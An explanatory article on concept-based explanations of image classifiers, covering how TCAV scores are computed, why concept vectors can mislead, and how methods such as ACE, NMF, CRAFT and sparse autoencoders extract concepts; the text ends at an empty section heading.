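# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: how they are made, tested and used

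## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does it claim?

A concept-based explanation describes how much a neural network's output depends on properties that a person can name. These properties, called concepts, include textures such as stripes, objects such as a ruler beside a mole in a medical photograph, and attributes such as a patient's sex. Researchers developed these explanations because a network computes with pixel values and long lists of internal numbers, which mean little to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. Most methods come from image classification, but some studies apply them to text, tabular records and medical scans.

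*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and much later work builds on it. The standard example comes from this paper. A network labels photographs, and we want to know whether stripes matter to its label "zebra".

### A network that labels zebras

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The zebra network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and chooses among zebra, fire engine, cucumber and hundreds of other classes. Its builders run it on many labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. They don't write any rules about zebras into it.

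The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are that layer's activations. If a layer produces 2,000 numbers, they can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, so every photograph has its own point. The last layer produces one score for each class, called the class output or logit, and the network's label is the class with the highest logit.

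A gradient measures how an output, such as the zebra logit, responds to small changes in the numbers it depends on. It lists how fast the logit rises or falls as each number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter by Li, explains that the gradient points in the direction that increases the logit fastest. The numbers can be the pixels of the photograph or the activations of a layer. With activations, the question about stripes becomes whether the zebra logit rises when the activations move a tiny step in the direction that stands for "striped". TCAV tests this on many zebra photographs and reports the share for which the logit rises.

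### Why pixel heatmaps fell short

The older kind of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the class output. It shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their features mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. A reader cannot tell whether the colour of these parts, their shape or both led to the label, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. Similarly, a bright patch over a zebra's flank could mean that stripes, strong contrast or the outline of the belly mattered. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability*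 that even an accurate map leaves this ambiguity.

The location is often not very informative either. According to *MACE* (2020), a paper proposing a concept-based alternative, heatmaps tend to cover almost the whole object, and the map for the predicted class looks nearly the same as the map for any other class.

Kim and colleagues tested what people learn from heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether each one depended mainly on the picture or on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at two kinds of heatmap and rated how important the picture and the caption were. Their ratings matched the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they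 were wrong as when they were right. In a different kind of user study, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heatmaps helped participants learn about certain image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

Moving from pixels to concepts loses some detail about individual images. TCAV gives a result for a whole class, and as De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) note in *Visual-TCAV*, it does not show where in an image the concept appears or measure how much the concept contributed to a particular prediction. Several later methods, including theirs, try to do both.

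### Where the concepts come from

In TCAV, a person supplies the concept as a set of examples. For stripes, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a contrasting set of random pictures. The sets can be small (Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one test), and the concept need not be one of the network's training labels. However, the method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

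Other methods extract candidate concepts from the activations. An algorithm searches for patterns that recur across many images of a class, and a person then inspects the matching image regions and names each pattern. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that the same pattern may highlight the body of an electric guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another, so no single name fits it.

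Supplied and extracted concepts both explain a network that has already been trained. Engineers build a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, to predict named concepts first and then compute its label from them. It is the best-known design in the field that Sinha and Zhang (2025) survey in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

### Four claims in one result

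Suppose an analyst reports that stripes are important to the zebra label. A reader could take this to mean any or all of the following:

- The layer encodes stripes, meaning that someone could recover from its activations whether a photograph contains them.
- The network uses stripes, meaning that the zebra logit depends on that information.
- The direction labelled "striped" stands for stripes, and not for something that tends to accompany them.
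- Another analyst who repeated the work on the same network would get the same result.

The usual evidence that a layer encodes a concept is a probe, a simple classifier that an analyst trains to predict the concept from the layer's activations alone. If the probe does well on new pictures, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit computes *i* + *j*, another computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output copies the unit that holds the full sum and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly from those two units, yet changing either of them would not change the output.

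A probe can detect information that a network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed for tense. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a comparable network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When the networks started from random word representations instead, accuracy in the past-tense condition fell to about 63%, still above chance. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could recover an object's colour perfectly from a late layer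 of an untrained image network, which had learned no task for which it could use colour.

To show that a network uses a concept, an analyst has to change something and observe the output. One way, described in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to remove a property from the activations and measure how the network's performance changes. Another is to remove the property from the input. The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. Earlier experiments used hybrid pictures, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant, and found that networks mostly labelled them by texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) observed the same tendency, but they could extract more information about shape from the later layers than the networks' labels reflected. This suggested that the networks encoded shape but made little use of it.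 In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) then suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary pictures. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away and only 28% when they scrambled local shape. Which cue determines the label when two conflict is therefore a poor guide to which one the network needs in ordinary pictures.

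A claim about use also has to say which output it is about. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, edited the background of photographs and slightly weakened the response of a fixed group of units in an image network. Weakening the units increased the background's effect on the contrast between one pair of classes and reduced it for another pair. The changes were tiny, about a ten-thousandth of a logit, but they had opposite signs, so the claim "the network uses the background" is incomplete.

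The name given to a direction needs its own evidence. Nicolson and colleagues note that calling a direction "striped" assumes that the label is complete and accurate, when the direction may encode both striped and red. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this assumption. For the concept "horse", the researchers trained a probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained an impostor probe, replacing the horse pictures with horse-free ones that the first probe had wrongly marked as horses. Across 148 concepts, impostor probes identified the concept with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some of that similarity follows from the procedure, since the ordinary probe picked the false positives. The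 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, because it was measured on pictures that neither probe had seen. Presumably the horse probes rely partly on fields, fences and riders. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that analysts often scrutinise extracted concepts, which have no name at first, but rarely question the ones they supplied themselves.

Repeating the analysis on the same network can give a different result, because the analyst draws new random pictures for each run, which changes the direction and therefore the score. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the same concept and network may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. A score of 0.5 indicates no consistent influence, so one analyst would report that stripes favour the zebra label and the other that they make no difference.

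### Faithfulness, reproducibility and plausibility

Three properties of explanations correspond only loosely to these claims. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Reproducibility is how well explanations agree when someone repeats the same analysis on the same network. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

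Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are only plausible. It explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words convincing and make better decisions, because highlighted content words signal a correct answer. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output, and a new run would pick different words.

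An explanation can be reproducible without being believable or accurate. A program that ignored the zebra network and ranked the available concepts' importance alphabetically would return the same list every time, with "awning" at the top. No reader would believe that list, and the network does not depend on awnings.

An explanation can be faithful without being convincing or reproducible. For example, most of the zebra photographs might come from one agency and carry its watermark, and the network might depend on that watermark. An analysis with very few random pictures could happen to rank "watermark" first, while a repeat ranks it near the bottom. The first result would be correct, but a reader who expected stripes would doubt it and a colleague could not reproduce it.

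The watermark case also shows why a reader's approval doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They describe a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, its plausibility makes it more likely to mislead the judge.

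They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the computation and will be wrong for some inputs, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given network, task or set of inputs. Faithfulness may also differ from one concept to the next. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an audit of concept explanations for medical images, compared a method that locates structures by segmentation with one based on a vision-language model. The segmentation method was more faithful for lesions in several datasets, while the vision-language method gave particularly consistent results for blood vessels.

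An analyst who reports that stripes matter to the zebra label may rely on a probe's accuracy, a sensitivity score, a significance test over repeated runs, an experiment that removes the stripes, or agreement among expert readers. Which of the four claims does each kind of evidence support?

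## How does a concept activation vector yield an importance score?

Kim and colleagues offer the TCAV score as evidence that a network uses a concept. The calculation is short, but the result depends on how the analyst finds the direction that represents the concept and on what can be learned from a tiny step along it.

### From example pictures to a direction

The analyst starts with a probe dataset, made up of a positive set of pictures that show the concept and a negative set, usually of random pictures. The analyst then chooses one layer, runs every picture through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. In an image network, a layer often produces a grid of *w* × *h* positions with *c* numbers at each. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a single list of *w* × *h* × *c* numbers, which we write as *f*(*x*) for a picture *x*. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

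The next step is to fit a linear classifier to the recorded activations. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and labels the picture by the sign of the total:

*v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* > 0 for "striped", and *v* · *f*(*x*) + *b* ≤ 0 for "random"

Here *v* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is *v* scaled to length 1.

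The separation is rarely perfect on new pictures. According to Nicolson and colleagues, these classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures they had not used for fitting, which is essential because a layer usually has far more activations than the analyst has pictures. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a late layer in ResNet50, a standard image network, with 100,352 activations. They used 120 pictures per CAV. With so many activations, a hyperplane can almost always separate 120 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Two sets of random pictures therefore also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test over repeated runs to reject meaningless vectors.

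To check what a vector responds to, they sorted other pictures by how closely their activations lined up with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which may relate to the suits CEOs wear. Martin (2019) used the same check in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis on TCAV, but warned that people easily find what they expect in sorted pictures.

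An analyst can also replace the random pictures with pictures of rival concepts, which produces a relative CAV. For stripes, Kim and colleagues used pictures of dots and meshes as the negative set. The score then measures the importance of stripes as opposed to dots and meshes, which is narrower than whether stripes matter at all. Many of their published results come from relative CAVs.

### From the direction to a score

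Let *h*(*a*) be the zebra logit that the rest of the network computes from the activations *a*. For a photograph *x*, the sensitivity of the logit to stripes is its rate of change as the activations move along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The middle expression is the change in the logit after a step of length ε along *v*, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. The expression on the right gives the same number directly, where ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations and the dot product is the component of this gradient along the CAV.

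The analyst computes *S*(*x*) for every photograph in a set *X* of zebra photographs and counts the positive results:

TCAV score = (number of *x* in *X* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of *x* in *X*)

Kim and colleagues index each symbol by concept, class and layer. The formulas above omit these indices because all three are fixed here, but each score is specific to one combination of concept, class and layer.

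A score of 1 means that a tiny step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for every photograph, and a score of 0.5 means that it would do so for half of them. A score of 0 means that no photograph had a positive sensitivity. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*, the formula treats negative and zero sensitivities alike. Martin obtained a score of 0 for a "banded" texture and the zebra class, and concluded that the texture hardly helped to predict zebras. The texture may have made no difference, but it may also have lowered the zebra logit in every photograph.

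### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Its length is 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit for each of four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Gradient · CAV | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |
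| C | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 | −0.1 | no |
| D | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Photographs A and B count the same, although the sensitivity for A is eight times as large. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead of the signs. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the sign is convenient because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity in a given network.

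The drawback is that very weak sensitivities can decide the score. If the CAV were (0.6, 0.8), which is about 16° away, the sensitivities would be 0.6, −0.1, −0.04 and 0.8. The score would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 only because B's sensitivity changed sign. Drawing a new set of random pictures can turn the vector in this way. Collecting more pictures makes the vector more stable, but Schnoor and colleagues show that this does not help with a photograph whose true sensitivity is zero. The estimate moves closer to zero, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative.

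Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth score. Each photograph contributes Φ(α*S*(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. α sets the curve's steepness, and a very large α brings back the original score. With α = 5, the four photographs average 0.75 for the first vector and 0.68 for the second, so the same turn of the CAV now makes a much smaller difference.

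In a late layer, images of pure noise received the same TCAV score for "striped" as real zebra photographs, although the two sets of sensitivities were distributed very differently. Martin tried counting only sensitivities above a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the noise images from the count and kept the zebras. To choose the threshold systematically, Martin proposed using the mean plus two standard deviations of the sensitivities for random CAVs.

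Schrouff and colleagues found a case where counting signs was misleading. They trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green independently of their orientation, so colour could not help, and the network classified every test image correctly. Its sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the effect of colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers.

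### A tiny step is not a removal

The sensitivity measures how the logit responds to an infinitesimal step from a photograph's existing activations, not how much the stripes contributed to the label. Suppose the zebra logit climbs steeply as stripes appear and then levels off. For a photograph full of stripes, the sensitivity is close to zero, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit a lot. Where stripes are barely present, the sensitivity may be high although they have contributed little so far. Schrouff and colleagues similarly point out that a high sensitivity is compatible with a predicted probability rising from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

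Their alternative adds up the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the photograph's activations. The baseline can be a black image, or the photograph's own activations with some of the concept removed. In the second case, the analyst subtracts a chosen amount *s* of the CAV, giving *a*′ = *a* − *sv*, and the result reduces to *h*(*a*) − *h*(*a*′), the drop in output when the activations move from *a* to *a*′. In the experiment with coloured bars, the path method with a black image as baseline no longer gave significant scores for colour. The method still relies on the CAV, however, so if a CAV meant to represent stripes does not do so, subtracting it removes something else.

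Large steps along a CAV can also give misleading results. When Martin moved the activations of sky pictures along the CAV for "striped", the probability of "zebra" rose towards 1, as expected. But moving any picture's activations far enough along the CAV for "sky" produced the label "ear". Presumably such large steps lead to activations that no real picture would produce, where the output is a poor guide to how the network treats skies.

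### Ways of fitting the vector

Kim and colleagues require only that the classifier be linear, so the analyst has to choose which one to use. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original software uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default. An SVM places the boundary to make the gap between the two sets as wide as possible. Only the pictures closest to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it lies, so leaving out one of them can change the CAV's direction. The software fits the SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps and involves some randomness, so the same pictures can produce different vectors.

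The official software also offers logistic regression, which estimates the probability that each picture is striped and finds the weights that make the correct labels most likely.

Martin proposed a simpler method, the difference of means. The analyst averages the activations of the positive pictures, averages those of the negative pictures, and subtracts:

*v* ∝ *m*₊ − *m*₋

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the two averages, and ∝ means the analyst still has to scale the result to length 1. Martin compared the methods on zebras and stripes in a late layer, with 100 combinations of negative pictures and training splits. The standard deviation of the TCAV score was 0.28 with the default SVM and 0.085 with the difference of means. Using 500 negative pictures instead of 50 reduced it further, to 0.042.

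Two later methods arrive at the same direction under other names. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, introduced the pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas PatternCAV predicts each activation from the label. When the label is simply yes or no, they prove that the answer is the difference of means. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the pictures from the average of the positive ones. With *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative pictures, and *m* as the overall average, a line of algebra gives

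*m*₊ − *m* = [*n*₋ / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)] × (*m*₊ − *m*₋)

The factor in square brackets is a positive number, so scaling the vector to length 1 removes it. PatternCAV, FastCAV and the difference of means therefore give the same CAV and the same score when used on the same pictures.

FastCAV's main advantage is speed. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it was 46 times faster than an SVM on average, and up to 64 times faster, which matters for recent networks whose last layers can have more than a million activations. They also show that it should find the same direction as an SVM if the activations of each set follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and if there are so many dimensions that nearly every picture helps to fix the SVM's boundary. They describe these assumptions as strong. The assumption of equal spread matters most for the meaning of a CAV.

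### Why the best classifier may point elsewhere

A classifier uses any activation that helps separate the two sets, including one that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations by 1 and don't change the second, while brightness, which varies from picture to picture, adds the same amount to both. The second activation carries no information about stripes on its own, but subtracting it from the first cancels out the brightness and makes stripes easier to detect. A good classifier will therefore give the second activation a negative weight. Its vector will point roughly along (1, −1), even though adding stripes to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0).

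Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated signals distractors and work out their effect exactly. In their two-dimensional case, the concept lies along the first axis, each activation has some noise of its own with variance σ², and there is further noise along a slanted line at an angle τ to the second axis. If the first weight is 1, the second weight that best suppresses the noise is

*w*₂ = −(sin τ cos τ) / (σ² + cos² τ)

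Logistic regression and SVMs both tend towards this weight, because it reduces noise and so makes the two sets easier to separate. When brightness affects both activations equally (τ = 45°) and σ² = 0.1, the formula gives a weight of −0.83, which puts the classifier's vector about 40° away from the concept.

An error of this size can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2) for some photograph. The sensitivity is 1 along the true direction, (1, 0), but 1 − 2 × 0.83 = −0.66 before scaling along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.83). TCAV would therefore count the photograph as one in which stripes do not raise the zebra logit.

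The units of the activations can have a similar effect. If a layer multiplies one activation by 10, the shift that the concept causes in it also grows tenfold. But in a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights, that activation's weight shrinks to a tenth, because the smaller weight now contributes the same amount to the prediction. If the concept and the CAV both pointed along (1, 1) before, the concept now points along (10, 1) and the CAV along (0.1, 1), almost 80° apart. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

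The difference of means avoids both errors if the distractor is unrelated to the concept. If the striped and random pictures are equally bright on average, brightness cancels out when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. If the striped pictures are brighter, the vector will contain brightness as well as stripes, and none of these estimators removes this form of entanglement.

Pahde and colleagues tested the methods on images in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They took the difference between the activations with and without the concept as the concept's true direction. PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the SVM in every layer they tested and on all three datasets, though the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The comparison somewhat favours PatternCAV, because its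 difference of means estimates the average of these differences.

A second test used TCAV scores on a set of synthetic birds. A single part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, and all the other parts varied at random. A network had to use the defining part, so that part's score should have been far from 0.5. PatternCAV gave scores of 0 or 1, the farthest possible from 0.5, in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the vectors from classifiers fell short of this. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. This measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, so it does not show whether the sign was right. For the wings in VGG16, however, maps of the sensitivity showed that noise in the SVM's vector had turned the overall result negative.

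Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for measuring sensitivity, but consider a classifier's vector better for detecting whether a picture contains the concept.

### When no flat boundary separates the concept

All of these estimators produce one direction for the whole layer, which can fail even when the layer encodes the concept clearly. Suppose striped pictures form two clusters, at 2 and −2 on the first axis, with random pictures around 0. No straight line separates the striped pictures from the random ones, and the difference of means is zero because the two averages coincide. An analyst who saw the linear classifier fail might conclude that the layer does not encode stripes, although a curved boundary would separate them.

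Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, represent a concept as a region of the activation space instead of a direction. The region can have a curved boundary, so it can include examples that lie in different parts of the space. They report that regions capture the spread of a concept's examples better than vectors do, and that the resulting explanations of whole classes agree better with human annotations. The agreement with annotations is weaker evidence about the network, because the network may not use everything that annotators see in the pictures.

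Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of sensitivity but let the direction vary from one picture to the next. They describe the concept by a function *c*(*a*), which need not be linear, and calculate how a small change in the concept affects the prediction. If the activations move in the direction in which *c* rises fastest, the change in the logit per unit of the concept is

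(∇*h* · ∇*c*) / |∇*c*|²

where |∇*c*| is the length of the gradient of *c*. In the example with two clusters, *c* could be the square of the first activation. Suppose that the zebra logit is also this square. At 2, both gradients are 4 along the first axis, and at −2 both are −4. The formula gives 1 in each case, which is correct, because more stripes mean a higher logit in both clusters. A fixed CAV pointing to the right would give sensitivities of 4 and −4. With equally many zebra photographs in each cluster, TCAV would report 0.5, which an analyst would read as no consistent influence.

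However, the analyst has to learn *c* or the region from examples, and a curved boundary usually requires more of them than a flat one.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues also checked their scores in a case where they knew something independently about what the network used. They took the four networks from their captioned-picture experiment, each trained with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". At 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead.

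Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions served as an approximate ground truth. High accuracy indicated that the network had relied on the picture. TCAV used one CAV for the picture, built from each class's images, and one for the caption, built from images in which all the pixels outside the caption had been shuffled.

The scores followed the accuracies closely. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture. Accuracy without captions and the score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable.

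This was a useful first check in 2017, because few explanation methods had been tested against a known answer. However, high accuracy without captions shows only that the picture was enough for the network to find the right label. A network that used both the picture and the caption could pass the same test, so it cannot show that the network ignored the caption. The concepts were also easy to tell apart. A whole picture of a cab is much easier to separate from a printed word than stripes are from the grass, body shape and other things that usually appear in photographs of zebras.

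## How do methods that find their own concepts attribute predictions to them?

TCAV needs a person to supply the concepts. Methods that find their own concepts have two steps in common, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Concept extraction produces a set of directions in the activation space, and concept attribution scores each direction by how much it contributes to the output.

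The second step is necessary because the layer may encode patterns that the network does not use, such as the grass in photographs of St Bernards.

### Activations as mixtures of concepts

Extraction starts with a table of activations, *A*, with one row for each picture and one column for each activation. An algorithm looks for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

*A* ≈ *UV*

Each row of *V* is a concept, written as a direction in the activation space. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one picture contains. Most methods use far fewer concepts than activations, so the product *UV* usually only approximates the activations.

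Suppose a layer has three activations, and an algorithm has extracted two concepts from a large set of zebra photographs. The rows of *V* are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). The analyst looks at the pictures that contain most of each and names them "stripes" and "grass". Three new photographs then break down as follows, where the two middle columns are *U*:

| Photograph | Activations | Stripes | Grass | Reconstruction |
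|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | (6, 3, 0) |
| B | (1.7, 3.6, 5.8) | 1 | 2 | (2, 3, 6) |
| C | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 3) |

For photograph B, one unit of stripes plus two units of grass gives (2, 3, 6), the closest these two concepts can come to the actual activations. The remaining difference, (−0.3, 0.6, −0.2), is information the two concepts do not capture.

Many pairs of tables *U* and *V* fit the same activations about equally well. Each method therefore restricts *U* or *V*, which amounts to an assumption about what a concept is.

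### What the extractors assume

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which assumes that each segment of a picture shows one concept. The researchers took 50 pictures of a class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. They resized every segment to the network's input size, with grey padding, and recorded its activations. They then used k-means to sort the segments into 25 clusters, assigning each segment to the nearest cluster centre. They kept the 40 segments closest to each centre and dropped clusters that were small or came from only a few pictures. They used each remaining cluster as the positive examples for a TCAV score.

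In the factorisation, the cluster centres are the rows of *V*, and each row of *U* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. So photograph B would have to count as either stripes or grass. Cutting pictures into segments makes such mixtures rarer, but a segment can still contain more than one thing.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures. It requires only that no entry of *U* or *V* be negative, so concepts can add to the activations but never cancel each other. The example above has this form. The activations must also be non-negative, which is common because many networks set negative values to zero after each layer.

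A third option, principal component analysis (PCA), allows negative entries but requires the concepts to be at right angles to one another. It gives the closest reconstruction for a given number of concepts, but a picture may then contain minus two units of a concept, which is hard to interpret. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, asked people to match a highlighted part of a picture to one of five concepts. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, people chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference between NMF and clustering was not significant.

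Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the same three algorithms on a ResNet50. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They also measured how much the directions changed when they extracted concepts from different subsets of the pictures. PCA scored 0.38, NMF 0.14 and k-means 0.08, where lower is more stable. They recommend NMF as a compromise.

Zhang and colleagues' method, invertible concept-based explanation (ICE), uses NMF. An image layer produces a list of activations for each position in the picture, and ICE makes each list a row of *A*. The entries of *U* then show where in the picture a concept appears. The analyst can also feed the product *UV* into the rest of the network to check how well the concepts reproduce the network's original output. ACE doesn't allow this check because it discards some segments and ignores how far the others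 lie from their cluster centres.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, applied NMF to the activations of picture crops, averaged over all positions in each crop. They used crops rather than ACE's padded segments because padding can itself affect the activations, whereas many modern networks are trained on cropped pictures. They included every picture the network assigned to a class, even wrongly, because using only correctly classified pictures can hide biases and failures. If a concept makes no sense to the analyst, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the patterns. When a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which the researchers link to training pictures of people clearing snow.

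These algorithms look for directions that describe the activations well, whether or not the output depends on them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, looked instead for directions from which the correct label could be recovered. They define the completeness of a set of concepts as

η = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance accuracy) / (the network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

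To measure the first accuracy, they train a small network to turn the concept amounts back into activations and run these through the rest of the original network. During extraction, they adjust the concept directions and the small network together to make the correct labels as likely as possible. The training also rewards directions that lie close to real image patches and differ from one another.

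On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The original classifier was right 90% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, so predictions made from the four concepts alone were right about 89% of the time. The concepts therefore contain nearly all the information needed for the label, but the classifier may use that information differently from the small network, which can learn its own way of combining the concepts.

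A single direction may be too narrow for some concepts. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues proposed in 2023, represents each concept as a subspace, such as a plane spanned by two directions. It splits the activations into one component for each concept and a residual, which add up exactly to the original activations (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). For example, if a concept covers the plane of the first two activations, (3, 4, 1) splits into the concept's component (3, 4, 0) and the residual (0, 0, 1). The analyst can then calculate how much of the output the concepts don't explain. However, a plane is harder to illustrate and name than a direction. HU-MCD (2025) also gives each concept several dimensions and is meant to make the results easier for people to understand.

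Sparse autoencoders assume that a layer encodes a great many concepts, of which any one input contains only a few. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, in this case the activations *a*. Its first half computes the amount of each concept as

max(0, *v* · *a* + *b*)

and its second half multiplies each concept's direction by its amount and adds up the results. Training rewards a close reconstruction that uses few concepts at a time. The constant *b* can act as a threshold. If *v* · *a* is 0.3 and *b* is −0.5, the amount is zero. There can be more concepts than activations, which the other extractors normally avoid.

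*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents this formula alongside TCAV's formula for a supplied concept, *v* · *a* + *b*, which has no cut-off at zero. Apart from the cut-off, the main difference is that the autoencoder learns *v* by trying to reconstruct the activations, while TCAV learns it from labelled examples.

### From amounts to contributions

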